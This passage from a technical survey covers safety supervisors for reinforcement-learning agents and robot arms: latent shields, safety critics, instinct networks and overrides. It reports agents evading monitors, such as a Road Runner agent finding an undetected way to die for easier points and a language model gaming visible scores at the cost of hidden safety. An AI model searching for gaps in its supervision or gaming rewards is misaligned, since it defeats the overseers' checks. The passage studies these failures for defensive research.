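| New grid each episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 158 | 92 |

The latent shield cut violations in the grid tests to about a seventh, while the shield with the real simulation eliminated them. With new grids, the latent shield prevented only 8 per cent of the violations during training, because it had to learn from the same accidents it was supposed to prevent. On the cliff with very unreliable controls, it did slightly better than the shield with the real simulation, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are best regarded as equal there. In that test, the latent shield simulated at most 20 futures per decision, against 1,024 for the other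 shield.

After a veto, an engineer can decode the imagined states into images and see the accident that the shield predicted. He et al. give this as an advantage over safety critics. They also found by inspection that their model's images stayed accurate for 10 steps, and that the images from the agent with the real simulation were worse. They suggest this may be because that agent never entered an unsafe state, so its world model had no examples of one.

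Decoded images can show only what the encoder kept. If two situations have the same latent state, the supervisor must give both the same verdict, even if only one is safe, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. For instance, an ordinary camera image of a cold hotplate may be identical to one of a hot hotplate. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that supervisors can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent state lacks the information that the safety rule depends on. The dynamics can also be wrong, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic world model may predict a harmless outcome for an unsafe action and so delay the veto.

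Designers can reduce the encoder problem by changing how they use the safety labels. Some train a classifier on top of a finished world model. This is simple, but the classifier cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. He and colleagues include the labels in the training of the world model itself, which rewards the encoder for keeping details that matter for safety. Others train a separate encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged.

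### Safety critics

A safety critic scores an action directly, without simulating what happens next. An early example was the Blocker in *Trial without Error*, which was trained on a human overseer's decisions. More recent critics learn from consequences, so they can give an action a bad score because of harm that occurs many steps later.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a supervisor on recorded transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and on a safety margin for each state. For each transition, training moves the critic's score Q(s, a) towards the discounted safety value from the previous section, using the best score of any action in s′ as the value of the next state. If every action in s′ scores badly, the action that led there gets a low score too. Over many updates, low scores spread back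 from the accident to the last decision that could have prevented it. At run time the supervisor evaluates Q once, without simulating anything, and vetoes the action if the score is below a small positive threshold, which allows for errors in learning.

The drawback of a critic is that its output gives very little information about why an action scored low. A low score for a robot arm's next movement could mean that the arm would hit a glass, drop its load or do something harmless that resembles an accident in the training data.

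In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the world model simulates 15 steps, and a critic extends the horizon to 30 steps, about two seconds of play. The paper illustrates the benefit with a robot beside a conveyor belt that leads into acid. A short simulation ends while the robot is still on the belt and apparently unharmed, but a critic can learn that being on the belt is dangerous.

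Suppose that a violation costs C. The cost of one imagined path is

cost = c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ¹³c₁₄ + V(s₁₅),

where cₜ is the predicted cost at step t and V(s₁₅) is the critic's estimate at the end of the simulation. Two critics make this estimate, and the shield takes the lower one to avoid exaggerating the danger. A path counts as a violation if its cost reaches γ²⁹C, the cost of a violation at step 30. With the paper's γ of 0.999, that is 0.97C. The critic's estimate is an average, however. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of losing a life immediately after the simulation and a 10 per cent chance of never losing one, a perfect critic returns 0.9C, and the path still counts as safe.

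The shield imagines 512 paths and lets the agent proceed if at least 99 per cent of them are safe. The paper gives a formula for how many samples are enough. To get within d of the true share with probability 1 − q, the shield needs

m ≥ ln(2/q) / (2d²)

samples. At 95 per cent confidence, 512 samples are accurate to within 0.06, while the 20 used in latent shielding are accurate only to within 0.30. The formula assumes that the world model is correct, so it covers only the error from sampling. More samples from a wrong model give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

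The researchers tried the method on two games, with one training run for each agent.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations during training fell by 27 per cent in Assault and by 69 per cent in Seaquest. The best score rose in one game and fell in the other. Because the experiments used single runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, the scores could easily change in a repeat. The paper calls its results preliminary.

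The Atari critic estimates the cost if the agent continues with its usual policy, while the critic of Tabbara and colleagues estimates how well things can still turn out if a policy trained only for safety takes over after the candidate action. The second estimate gives the agent more freedom, provided the safety policy takes over in time.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested an exact simulator, learned world models and safety critics on the same problem. The primary agents were three vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands for a robot arm. The best known, π0.5, succeeded in 88.0 per cent of episodes on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, but only 70.5 per cent were free of safety violations.

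An episode was unsafe if the arm moved an object unrelated to the task more than 5 mm, pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, collided with itself, or tilted a carried object past the limit, which was 15 degrees in most tasks and 30 degrees on LIBERO-10.

These policies are partly random, so one policy can propose several different movements in the same situation. At each decision, Bolla's supervisor had up to 16 candidate movements, each a half-second run of 10 motor commands. The robot carried out the first five commands of the chosen candidate before the next decision.

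The supervisor saves the state of the simulator, runs the first of the policy's 16 candidates in it and restores the saved state. If the candidate causes no violation, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the supervisor simulates the other 15 and chooses the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback movements, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object it should not touch.

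Because the robot existed only in simulation, the predictions were exact. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, it rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, while task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 per cent. The supervisor replaced fewer than 5 per cent of this policy's decisions.

Bolla then tested whether a learned model could replace the simulator. He trained six critics on 46,202 decisions, each with 16 candidate actions labeled by the simulator. Five critics received the candidate action together with object positions, camera images or the policy's internal features. The sixth received only the state, with no information about the candidate action.

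The usual score for such a critic is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe action a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect critic scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Bolla calculated a pooled score, which mixes candidate actions from all decisions, to measure detection. He also calculated a within-decision score on contested decisions, where some candidates are safe and others are not. This score measures ranking by comparing only candidates for the same decision.

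The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a robot reaches into a crowded shelf, where 12 of its 16 candidate movements would knock something over, and later moves through open space, where only 1 of 16 would. A critic that ignores the candidates could return a risk of 0.75 for every movement at the shelf and 0.06 for every movement in the open. Its pooled AUROC would be a respectable 0.86, but it could not help the robot find one of the four safe movements at the shelf, because it would give all 16 the same score.

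Bolla's critics behaved much like this.

| Model | Detection (pooled AUROC) | Ranking (within-decision AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics that receive the candidate | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.551 to 0.560 |
| Critic that receives only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 |
| Learned dynamics model | – | 0.571 |
| Latent world model based on camera images | – | 0.46 and 0.45 on two benchmarks |

The critic that wasn't given the action detected danger as well as the best of the others. The pooled score therefore mostly measured how dangerous the situation was, rather than the action. A supervisor that relied on such a critic would flag everything the robot tried near a fragile object as dangerous, including movements that would take it safely away.

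The critics were of some use for choosing safe actions. At contested decisions where the first candidate was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe alternative 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a random choice. The exact simulator always picks a safe candidate in these cases because it labels every candidate correctly.

Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. The learned dynamics model and the latent world model in the table both ranked candidates with close to chance accuracy. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, which generates video of what will happen. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm for assuming that nothing moved. In 26 decisions, positions taken from its video led to a safe choice 42 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent by chance. Positions taken from the true future frames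 led to a safe choice only 65 per cent of the time, so part of the difficulty was measuring small movements from images.

In a second set of experiments, Bolla kept the simulator's physics the same but added random errors to its starting information about the position of every object the robot was not touching. In the full runs, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.45, 0.9 or 2.7 mm along each horizontal axis, which put the objects a median of 0.53, 1.06 or 3.18 mm from their true positions.

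The largest of these errors removed 70 per cent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of tasks, and 34 per cent on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 figure is uncertain because its interval overlaps with the interval for exact positions. Some of the loss came from how the supervisor counted violations. If a wrong reading made an object appear to have already moved more than 5 mm, the supervisor could not register a new violation when the robot pushed it. With this effect removed, the losses were 39 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial and 21 per cent on LIBERO-10.

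In tests on stored decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, the simulator still detected decisions with an unsafe first candidate at an AUROC of 0.95 when its median position error was 2.35 mm. But the share of decisions at which it picked a safe alternative fell from 100 to 61 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. This is probably because the candidates differ by only a few millimetres, so a small error can change which movement is predicted to miss a cup, even though it hardly affects whether the arm is predicted to be near one.

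These tests measured only whether objects moved too far. When all the safety rules were included, a position error of 0.01 mm lowered correct choices on LIBERO-Spatial from 100 to 82 per cent. No camera system will provide that accuracy. LIBERO-10 was less sensitive to position error, with 82 per cent of choices correct at a median error of 9.42 mm. A 10 per cent error in friction had a larger effect there, lowering correct choices to between 64 and 69 per cent.

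Real position estimates reduced the safety gain more than their median error would suggest. A neural network that read positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects unrelated to the task. With random noise of almost the same median, the safety gain was 6.5 points higher. The network's errors varied more, reaching 3.4 mm at the 90th percentile for these objects and 19.5 mm for objects that the robot had to handle. In a quarter of all decisions, the errors caused the supervisor to treat a rule as already broken, so it could no longer flag violations of that rule.

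Bolla concludes that designers should judge a world model for safety by how well it ranks actions in the same state. One of his own results partly weakens this conclusion. When he removed the ranking and let the supervisor try only the two fallback movements after an unsafe first candidate, safety came within 0.8 points of the full system on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. So for π0.5, most of the benefit came from comparing one proposed movement with a simple retreat. That comparison still used the exact simulator, so it does not show that a learned critic with a fallback would do equally well.

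The critics may also have had too little of the right training data. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions were contested, less than 4 per cent, and all came from one policy. In a later check, adding more contested decisions improved the ranking slightly, but giving extra weight to the existing ones did not measurably help.

*DIVER* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) had more success with a related idea. It trained a model to choose among a robot's candidate movements, giving more weight to states where the candidates differed strongly. Task success rose by up to 13.6 per cent over using a single candidate and by up to 3.4 per cent over the strongest competing method. But the model learned to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and an attempt can succeed even if the robot knocks over a glass along the way. Nobody has yet shown that the method improves the choice of safe movements in Bolla's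 tests.

The exact simulator cannot simply take over either. The robot needed a decision every quarter of a second, but on Bolla's computer the check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first candidate was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not. A real robot would also need a model of its surroundings accurate to within millimetres.

### Changing the definition of unsafe

All these predictors learn or receive a definition of "unsafe" before the robot starts work, which is inconvenient if the rule changes. For example, a robot that sweeps sweets across a table may have to keep them out of one corner one day and collect them there the next. AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, lets the user change the rule at run time by supplying an image of the situation to avoid.

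The encoder turns this image into a latent state, and the supervisor measures how similar the predicted state is to it. The world model's own measure of similarity works badly, because two images can look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. The researchers therefore trained a small extra network, the failure projector, to emphasise the features that matter, such as the positions of objects. If p and p_c are the projector's outputs for the predicted state and the user's image, the predicted state is unsafe when

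sim(p, p_c) ≥ τ,

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a threshold.

The system uses labelled examples to set the threshold, τ. The user supplies pairs of images that show the same kind of failure, and the system calculates how similar the two images in each pair are. With 99 pairs and a target of 90 per cent, it sets τ at the similarity of the 90th most similar pair. A new pair of the same kind then has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. This method, conformal prediction, assumes that the new cases resemble the examples.

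The supervisor also has to recognise states from which harm can no longer be avoided. Agrawal and colleagues trained the supervisor's safety value function on imagined futures, each time choosing a random image from the training data as the thing to avoid.

The first test of AnySafe used a simulated car and 50 different forbidden images, and compared its verdicts with accurate values computed on a grid. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, was 0.942. A supervisor trained for one fixed forbidden area reached 0.965, so AnySafe's flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the failure projector, AnySafe reached only 0.755. When the car started in a truly safe state, AnySafe's fallback policy kept it safe in 92.4 per cent of cases.

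The user can also change how much distance the supervisor keeps. The researchers labelled images as similar if the car's positions were within a threshold distance of each other, and they changed only this threshold between tests. With thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m, respectively.

On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeps in which a human operator had pushed objects towards a forbidden area. AnySafe kept the objects beyond the required distance almost the whole time. In a separate test, the researchers chose a new area that lay between two areas for which they had trained fixed supervisors. AnySafe recognised the new area as unsafe, but none of the fixed supervisors did.

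The image must still resemble something in the world model's training data. The method also needed 300 labelled recordings for the projector and 4,000 labelled images to set the threshold for the real robot. The 90 per cent guarantee applies to the similarity measure, not to the learned value function that makes the final decision.

Tabbara and colleagues describe what to avoid in words instead of with an image, which helps when no picture of the accident exists. Their critic takes camera images and a written rule, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. Training it requires a label for each combination of scene and rule, so they also tested eleven vision-language models as automatic labellers on scenes from 5,000 simulated robot movements. Their supervisor reduced violations, but it transferred only partly to rules not seen in training. The system accepts new rules even if it can't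 enforce them, so the owner has to test each one before relying on it.

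## Protecting an agent that does not know about the hazard

The main advantage of a separate supervisor is that it can protect an agent that does not know about the danger. The warehouse robot might be unaware of the oil in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The agent may be unable to observe the oil, as when it steers by its outdated map. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) give a household example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Switching on a light is useful and nearly always safe, but unsafe during a gas leak. An agent without a gas sensor cannot tell the two situations apart, so no reward or punishment can teach it to leave the light off only when there is gas.

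An agent may observe an oil spill but have no reason to avoid it. A robot whose camera clearly shows the spill will still drive through it if its reward counts only deliveries and moves. Some rewards even give the agent an incentive to enter the hazard.

The agent may also not know that a supervisor overrides its actions. If a robot sends the command "east" and the supervisor moves it one cell north instead, the robot sees what looks like a wheel fault. This makes little difference to a robot with a fixed policy, but it distorts what a learning robot concludes from its experience.

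### The argument and its premises

The case for a sentinel that protects such a robot rests on five premises:

1. The sentinel perceives the hazard or has it in its model, and its definition of "unsafe" covers it.
2. It receives every action before the robot carries it out.
3. It predicts correctly where the action leads.
4. It can stop the action.
5. The robot always has a safe alternative.

Suppose that "safe" rules out doomed states as well as unsafe ones. If the robot starts in a safe state and the premises hold at every step, each action it carries out leads to another safe state, so it never reaches the oil. The premises don't depend on what the robot knows, and neither does the veto rule, since the policy π does not appear in it. The same protection therefore applies to a robot that picks its moves at random and to an expert driver.

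Carr and colleagues tested random agents of this kind. In one simulated task, the agent had to get out of a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move would take it. An agent that chose at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. When a supervisor removed the unsafe moves from its choices, the agent could not crash, and it reached the exit by chance after about 47 steps. Protection does not make an agent competent, though. In another task, where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, supervision raised the random agent's success rate only from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent.

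Some supervisors do depend on the agent. The latent shield of He and colleagues simulates the agent's policy, so a different policy can change whether it blocks the same action.

The first premise can hold even if the supervisor cannot see the full state, as in Carr and colleagues' experiments. Their supervisor kept a list of every state that was consistent with the observations and actions so far, and allowed an action only if the agent would still have a plan that was safe in all of them. In the warehouse, a partly blocked camera might establish that there is oil in either cell 7 or cell 8. This type of supervisor would keep the robot out of both cells until the view cleared. It has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The guarantee fails if something happens that is impossible under its model.

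The table tests the premises on the warehouse robot.

| Premise | Why it holds | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentinel knows the hazard | The ceiling camera records the oil, and oily cells count as unsafe | A shelf hides cell 7, or nobody has listed oil as a hazard |
| It receives every action | All commands pass through a switch between the computer and the motors | A technician drives the robot with a handset wired straight to the motors |
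| It predicts correctly | Moving east from cell 6 leads to cell 7 | A heavy load makes the robot slide further than the model predicts |
| It can stop the action | The switch lets nothing through until the verdict arrives | The switch lets commands through after half a second without a verdict |
| A safe alternative exists | The robot can wait in cell 6 | The oil spreads into cell 6 and all the cells around it |

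Before the robot starts work, engineers can test the wiring by sending forbidden commands and checking that the motors stay still. They can sometimes also find situations in which the robot has no safe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is impossible to compute a shield for such a situation, so a designer who computes the shield beforehand will discover the problem.

A hidden spill or a wrong prediction is more dangerous because the sentinel passes the fatal move without warning, just as it would pass a good one. The robot's ignorance also does the most harm in these cases. Suppose the sentinel misses one oily move in 100. A robot that knows about oil and avoids it 99 times in 100 by itself ends up in it once in 10,000 approaches, if the two kinds of mistake are independent. A hazard-unaware robot proposes the move every time, so it ends up in the oil once in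 100 approaches. If the shelf always hides cell 7, the unaware robot drives into the oil every time. If the sentinel does not know about a hazard either, no part of the system can avoid it.

The argument is therefore valid, but it makes safety depend entirely on the supervisor, because the agent does not provide the second line of defence that an agent that understood the danger would.

### A human overseer and the Blocker

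*Trial without Error* tested this arrangement in 2017, first with a person as the supervisor and then with the Blocker, the classifier trained on that person's decisions. The researchers used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a strip at the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up |
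| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's action went ahead without the shot |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent had to choose again |

The set-up favoured the supervisor. The researchers slowed the games down so that a person could check every action, and chose only catastrophes that the right move could prevent at the last moment.

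Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The human phase lasted about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. To avoid missing hazards, the researchers could start with a very low threshold for blocking and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

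Pong is the best test of a hazard-unaware agent, because nothing in the game's score discourages the paddle from entering the forbidden strip. The researchers trained the Blocker while one agent was playing, then used it to supervise others, including agents with different neural networks, an agent with a different learning method, and an agent that had previously earned points for entering the strip. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe by all of them, and they still mastered the game. The result for the last agent strongly supports the argument, since this agent had learned to seek out the hazard. But the hazard was very simple, and 120 labelled examples were enough for the Blocker to learn it. The Blocker also had a better view of the game, since it received larger images in colour while the agents received small grey ones.

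An early version of the Blocker eventually failed in Road Runner, a game in which the player earns points while running from a coyote. Learning agents are known to discover that if they die at the right moment, they repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't stop it, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

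The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The agent in Road Runner could find the Blocker's mistakes without knowing that the Blocker existed. It tried many things at random and repeated whatever earned points, which amounts to a search for the supervisor's mistakes whenever the hazard earns points. The sentinel does not need the agent to know about the hazard, but the agent's incentives still affect how accurate the sentinel has to be. An agent that gains from the oil will keep returning to any gap it finds in the supervision, whereas an indifferent agent will come across a gap only by accident.

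The human labour also limits the method. *Trial without Error* estimates it as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes all the time. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would have had a ratio of about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. A safer agent thus makes its supervisor more expensive to train. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

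### Instinct networks

One way to avoid the human labour is to train a supervisor on collisions in a place where they do no damage, then move it to a place where they would. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, tried this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Instinct networks are named after instincts such as an animal's inborn avoidance of predators, which protect it before it has learned anything.

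The instinct network receives the agent's observation and its proposed action a_P. It returns an action of its own, a_I, and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out the mixture

a = m a_P + (1 − m) a_I.

If m is 1, the agent's proposal goes through unchanged, and if m is 0, the instinct network has full control. At values in between, the network can weaken or redirect the movement, which a plain veto cannot do. The network does not explicitly predict the next state.

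Grbic and Risi trained the network in two phases. They first taught a policy to reach a series of goals in an arena with no hazards. They then froze this policy and added 24 hazard zones to the arena. The policy, which had no experience of hazards, drove through them again and again and so supplied the instinct network with plenty of collisions to learn from. The network's reward at each step was

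(1 − hH) m r D,

where r is the progress towards the goal, h is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and H and D are constants, which they set to 100 and 15.

If the agent makes progress of 0.01 in a clear area, the network receives a reward of 0.15 for leaving the agent alone (m = 1) and 0 for taking over (m = 0). If the same step ends in a hazard, the reward is −14.85 for leaving the agent alone and 0 for taking over. The network therefore learns to intervene only near a hazard. Without the factor m, it would have no direct incentive to let the agent work.

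The finished network then supervised untrained agents on two different tasks, pressing the right button out of four and pushing a box to a goal. Grbic and Risi compared these agents with two kinds of unsupervised agent, one that started from scratch and one that had already practised on the first task.

In ten runs of the button task, the supervised agents had a median of 608 collisions during training, over about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Both kinds of unsupervised agent collided far more often, although practice on the first task helped. On the box task, the unsupervised agents had large spikes of collisions, while the supervised agents avoided the hazards almost completely. The supervised agents were slightly less successful at pressing buttons, because they moved more carefully, and about as successful at pushing the box.

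These new agents did not know about the hazards at the start, but they could learn to avoid them by themselves, because their sensors detected the hazards and they lost points for entering them. The experiment shows that an instinct network can protect a new agent until it has learned about the hazards, but it does not test an agent that never learns about them. The hazards also looked the same in all three tasks, so the network did not have to recognise a new one.

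### What a learning agent makes of vetoes

When a supervisor replaces one action with another, it also changes the experience the agent learns from. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that this can break the link between an action and its reward.

Suppose the loading dock is four moves east of cell 6. The direct route is worth 50 − 4 = 46 points, and the six-move detour round the oil is worth 44. The robot's map shows no oil, so it proposes moving east. The sentinel sends it north instead, and the robot completes the detour for 44 points. What the robot learns depends on which action it credits with this result. For simplicity, we assume that it replaces its old estimate with each new result.

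| How the robot records the result | Value of east | Value of north | Next proposal in cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the veto | 46 | 44 | East |
| Credit to its own proposal, east | 44 | 44 | Either |
| Credit to the action carried out, north | 46 | 44 | East |
| Credit to its own proposal, minus 10 points for the veto | 34 | 44 | North |

If the robot credits the reward to the action it proposed, it learns to value driving east as highly as the detour, although the 44 points came from going north. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the supervisor chose. This keeps the estimate for north accurate, but the robot never gets evidence about east. It therefore still values east at 46 and proposes it on every trip, and the sentinel vetoes it. The robot learns to choose the detour itself only from the penalty for a blocked proposal.

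*Trial without Error* used such a penalty, which had a side effect in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen. After the human overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the far left, where it had learned it would not lose points. It hardly ever went under the other two barriers, so the Blocker got no examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that they would have needed to watch for 70 hours to collect enough. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

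A veto does not prevent an agent from learning altogether. Let σ(s, a) be the action that the agent actually carries out when it proposes a in state s. The probability of reaching s′ is then

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, σ(s, a)).

As long as σ stays the same, this is just another Markov decision process, in which the command "east" moves the robot north from cell 6. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learning method that converges without a shield therefore also converges with one, provided the shield's corrections are fixed. If the supervisor is still learning, the decision process keeps changing and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

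Even with a fixed supervisor, an agent that doesn't know about the overrides can get stuck. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes an agent in Safety Gym whose goal lies on the far side of a hazard. The agent steers straight for the goal, the supervisor brakes at the edge of the hazard, and the agent steers for the goal again. There is a safe way around the hazard, but neither the agent's policy nor the braking policy takes it. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect this conflict caused the wide variation in agents' rewards that they saw when they first applied their shield in Safety Gym.

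Their remedy is to give the agent's own policy some information about safety. In the simplest version, training no longer maximises the return G but

G − αG_C,

where G_C is the expected cost of future violations and α sets how much that cost matters. Unlike the penalty in *Trial without Error*, this one depends on predicted violations and not on whether the supervisor blocked anything.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared this agent with an unshielded one that had only an adjustable penalty for violations. In the easiest task, the shielded agent committed 9,354 violations over a million frames of training, while the unshielded agent committed 24,996. Their final rewards were 17.3 and 19.2, respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

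The simple penalty did less well in longer training. Over 10 million frames, the agent's performance appeared to diverge, and its reward ended at 16.6, compared with 19.5 and 18.7 for two more elaborate penalties. With the simple penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the expected penalty, so an unsafe route may still look worthwhile. One of the more elaborate penalties mostly removes this incentive by also giving the agent little credit for reward on any imagined path that contains a violation.

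### Withdrawing the supervisor

An agent trained under a supervisor may stay dependent on it. A robot that still assigns a value of 46 to moving east will drive into the oil on the first day without the sentinel. Penalizing the agent for blocked proposals reduces this risk, but that was not enough for the agents in *Trial without Error*.

In Pong, the researchers had a human block all catastrophes at first, then removed the blocking. After that, the only safeguard was a penalty for each catastrophe, which was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the episode. The agent mostly avoided the forbidden strip, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero.

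To find the cause, the researchers counted how often an agent still under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe. The agent normally chose its moves partly at random, so they tested it with and without that randomness, and with learning switched on and off.

| Choice of moves | Still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the preferred move | Yes | 0.079 |
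| Partly random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the preferred move | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off the learning did. The researchers conclude that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the strip, it no longer gets reminders that the strip is bad, and further training on other situations gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A supervised agent is reminded by a harmless veto whenever it tries such a move, whereas an unsupervised one has to cause another catastrophe to get the same reminder.

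Carr and colleagues had more success with withdrawing a shield. They trained agents under one for 1,000 episodes, then removed it either all at once or gradually. In the gradual method, the shield acted with probability p at each step, and the researchers lowered p from 1 to 0. While they did so, an agent occasionally carried out an unsafe action and lost points for it. The counts below cover 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each, and are averages over six simulated tasks.

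| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden withdrawal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual withdrawal | 27 | 5 |

Withdrawing the shield gradually prevented more than 99 per cent of the violations, while withdrawing it suddenly prevented only about half of those after learning. This suggests that the agents learned little about the hazards from the shield alone and needed to experience a few violations. During gradual withdrawal, the shield was still active most of the time, which kept these violations rare.

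The result is less useful for the robot with the outdated map. The agents lost points for entering a forbidden state, and in the withdrawal tests plotted in the paper, they also received the supervisor's list of states they might be in. They had both the information and the incentive to avoid the hazards themselves. A robot that cannot detect oil has nothing to learn from, even if its owner removes the sentinel slowly. If entering some of the forbidden states would be unfortunate but not critical to safety, Carr and colleagues recommend withdrawing shields that are too cautious. Five violations may be acceptable in such cases, but not when each violation injures somebody.

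### Learning a hidden danger from one bit

Language models may need far fewer bad experiences. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested whether they can work out a hidden safety rule from unexplained warnings. A model plans a route through a small grid, then receives its score and a one-bit warning for each dangerous step. After three attempts, it writes up to ten rules for itself. Only these rules carry over to the next round, and the model's weights never change.

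In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing it down jams it permanently in a corner, while pushing it sideways means taking a detour that lowers the visible score from 45 to 43. A score hidden from the model subtracts 10 points if the box is jammed. After one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe.

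Gallego ran three rounds in each of five grids and repeated everything three times. In the last round, the median number of warnings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was zero in every grid. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash also reached zero in five office-style tasks described in text, such as migrating a database. The hidden scores varied more, and Claude's median was 25 out of a possible 41 in a grid where misbehaviour lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present.

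Models that reflected on their visible score alone sometimes got worse. In a simulated boat race, Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10 over two rounds as it looked for ways to earn more visible points. But these models' instructions included the message "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even the dangerous ones. This false information probably makes the warnings look more valuable than they are, because the models without warnings were also misled.

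The models still performed fairly well when some warnings were false. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average. It did not fall in two of the grids, but fell by 59 per cent in another. Gallego did not test missing warnings, but expects them to do more harm than false ones.

In this experiment, the warning comes only after the box is in the corner, so no action is blocked and the model learns from damage it has already done. A sentinel's veto would give the same one bit of information before the action, and a language model could perhaps infer the rule from vetoes without causing any damage. Gallego did not test this. Apart from the false alarms he added, his warnings were also guaranteed to be correct because the program that issued them had access to the hidden score, whereas a sentinel has to rely on its prediction.

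An agent also cannot learn from one bit why an action is unsafe. In another grid, the warning was for pressing a button that stops anyone from interrupting the agent. Claude wrote that the button's cell was "a dangerous hazard" and correctly avoided it, but the rule it wrote left out interruption. A warehouse robot that cannot see oil could similarly write "avoid cell 7" after a few vetoes. The rule would keep it out of this spill but would not help with the next one in cell 9, and the robot would keep avoiding cell 7 after someone had mopped the floor.

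## How a sentinel differs from a shield

The warehouse sentinel predicts a move's consequences when the robot proposes it. A shield, in the original sense, relies on calculations completed before the robot starts work. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed such shields for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), following earlier work by Bloem and others on enforcing safety rules at run time. Their shield comes with a proof that the agent never breaks the rule, provided the environment behaves as the designer described it.

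### A game against the environment

A designer builds the shield in four steps.

1. The designer writes the safety specification, usually as a formula in temporal logic. A program turns it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state after every observation and action. It enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks the rule.
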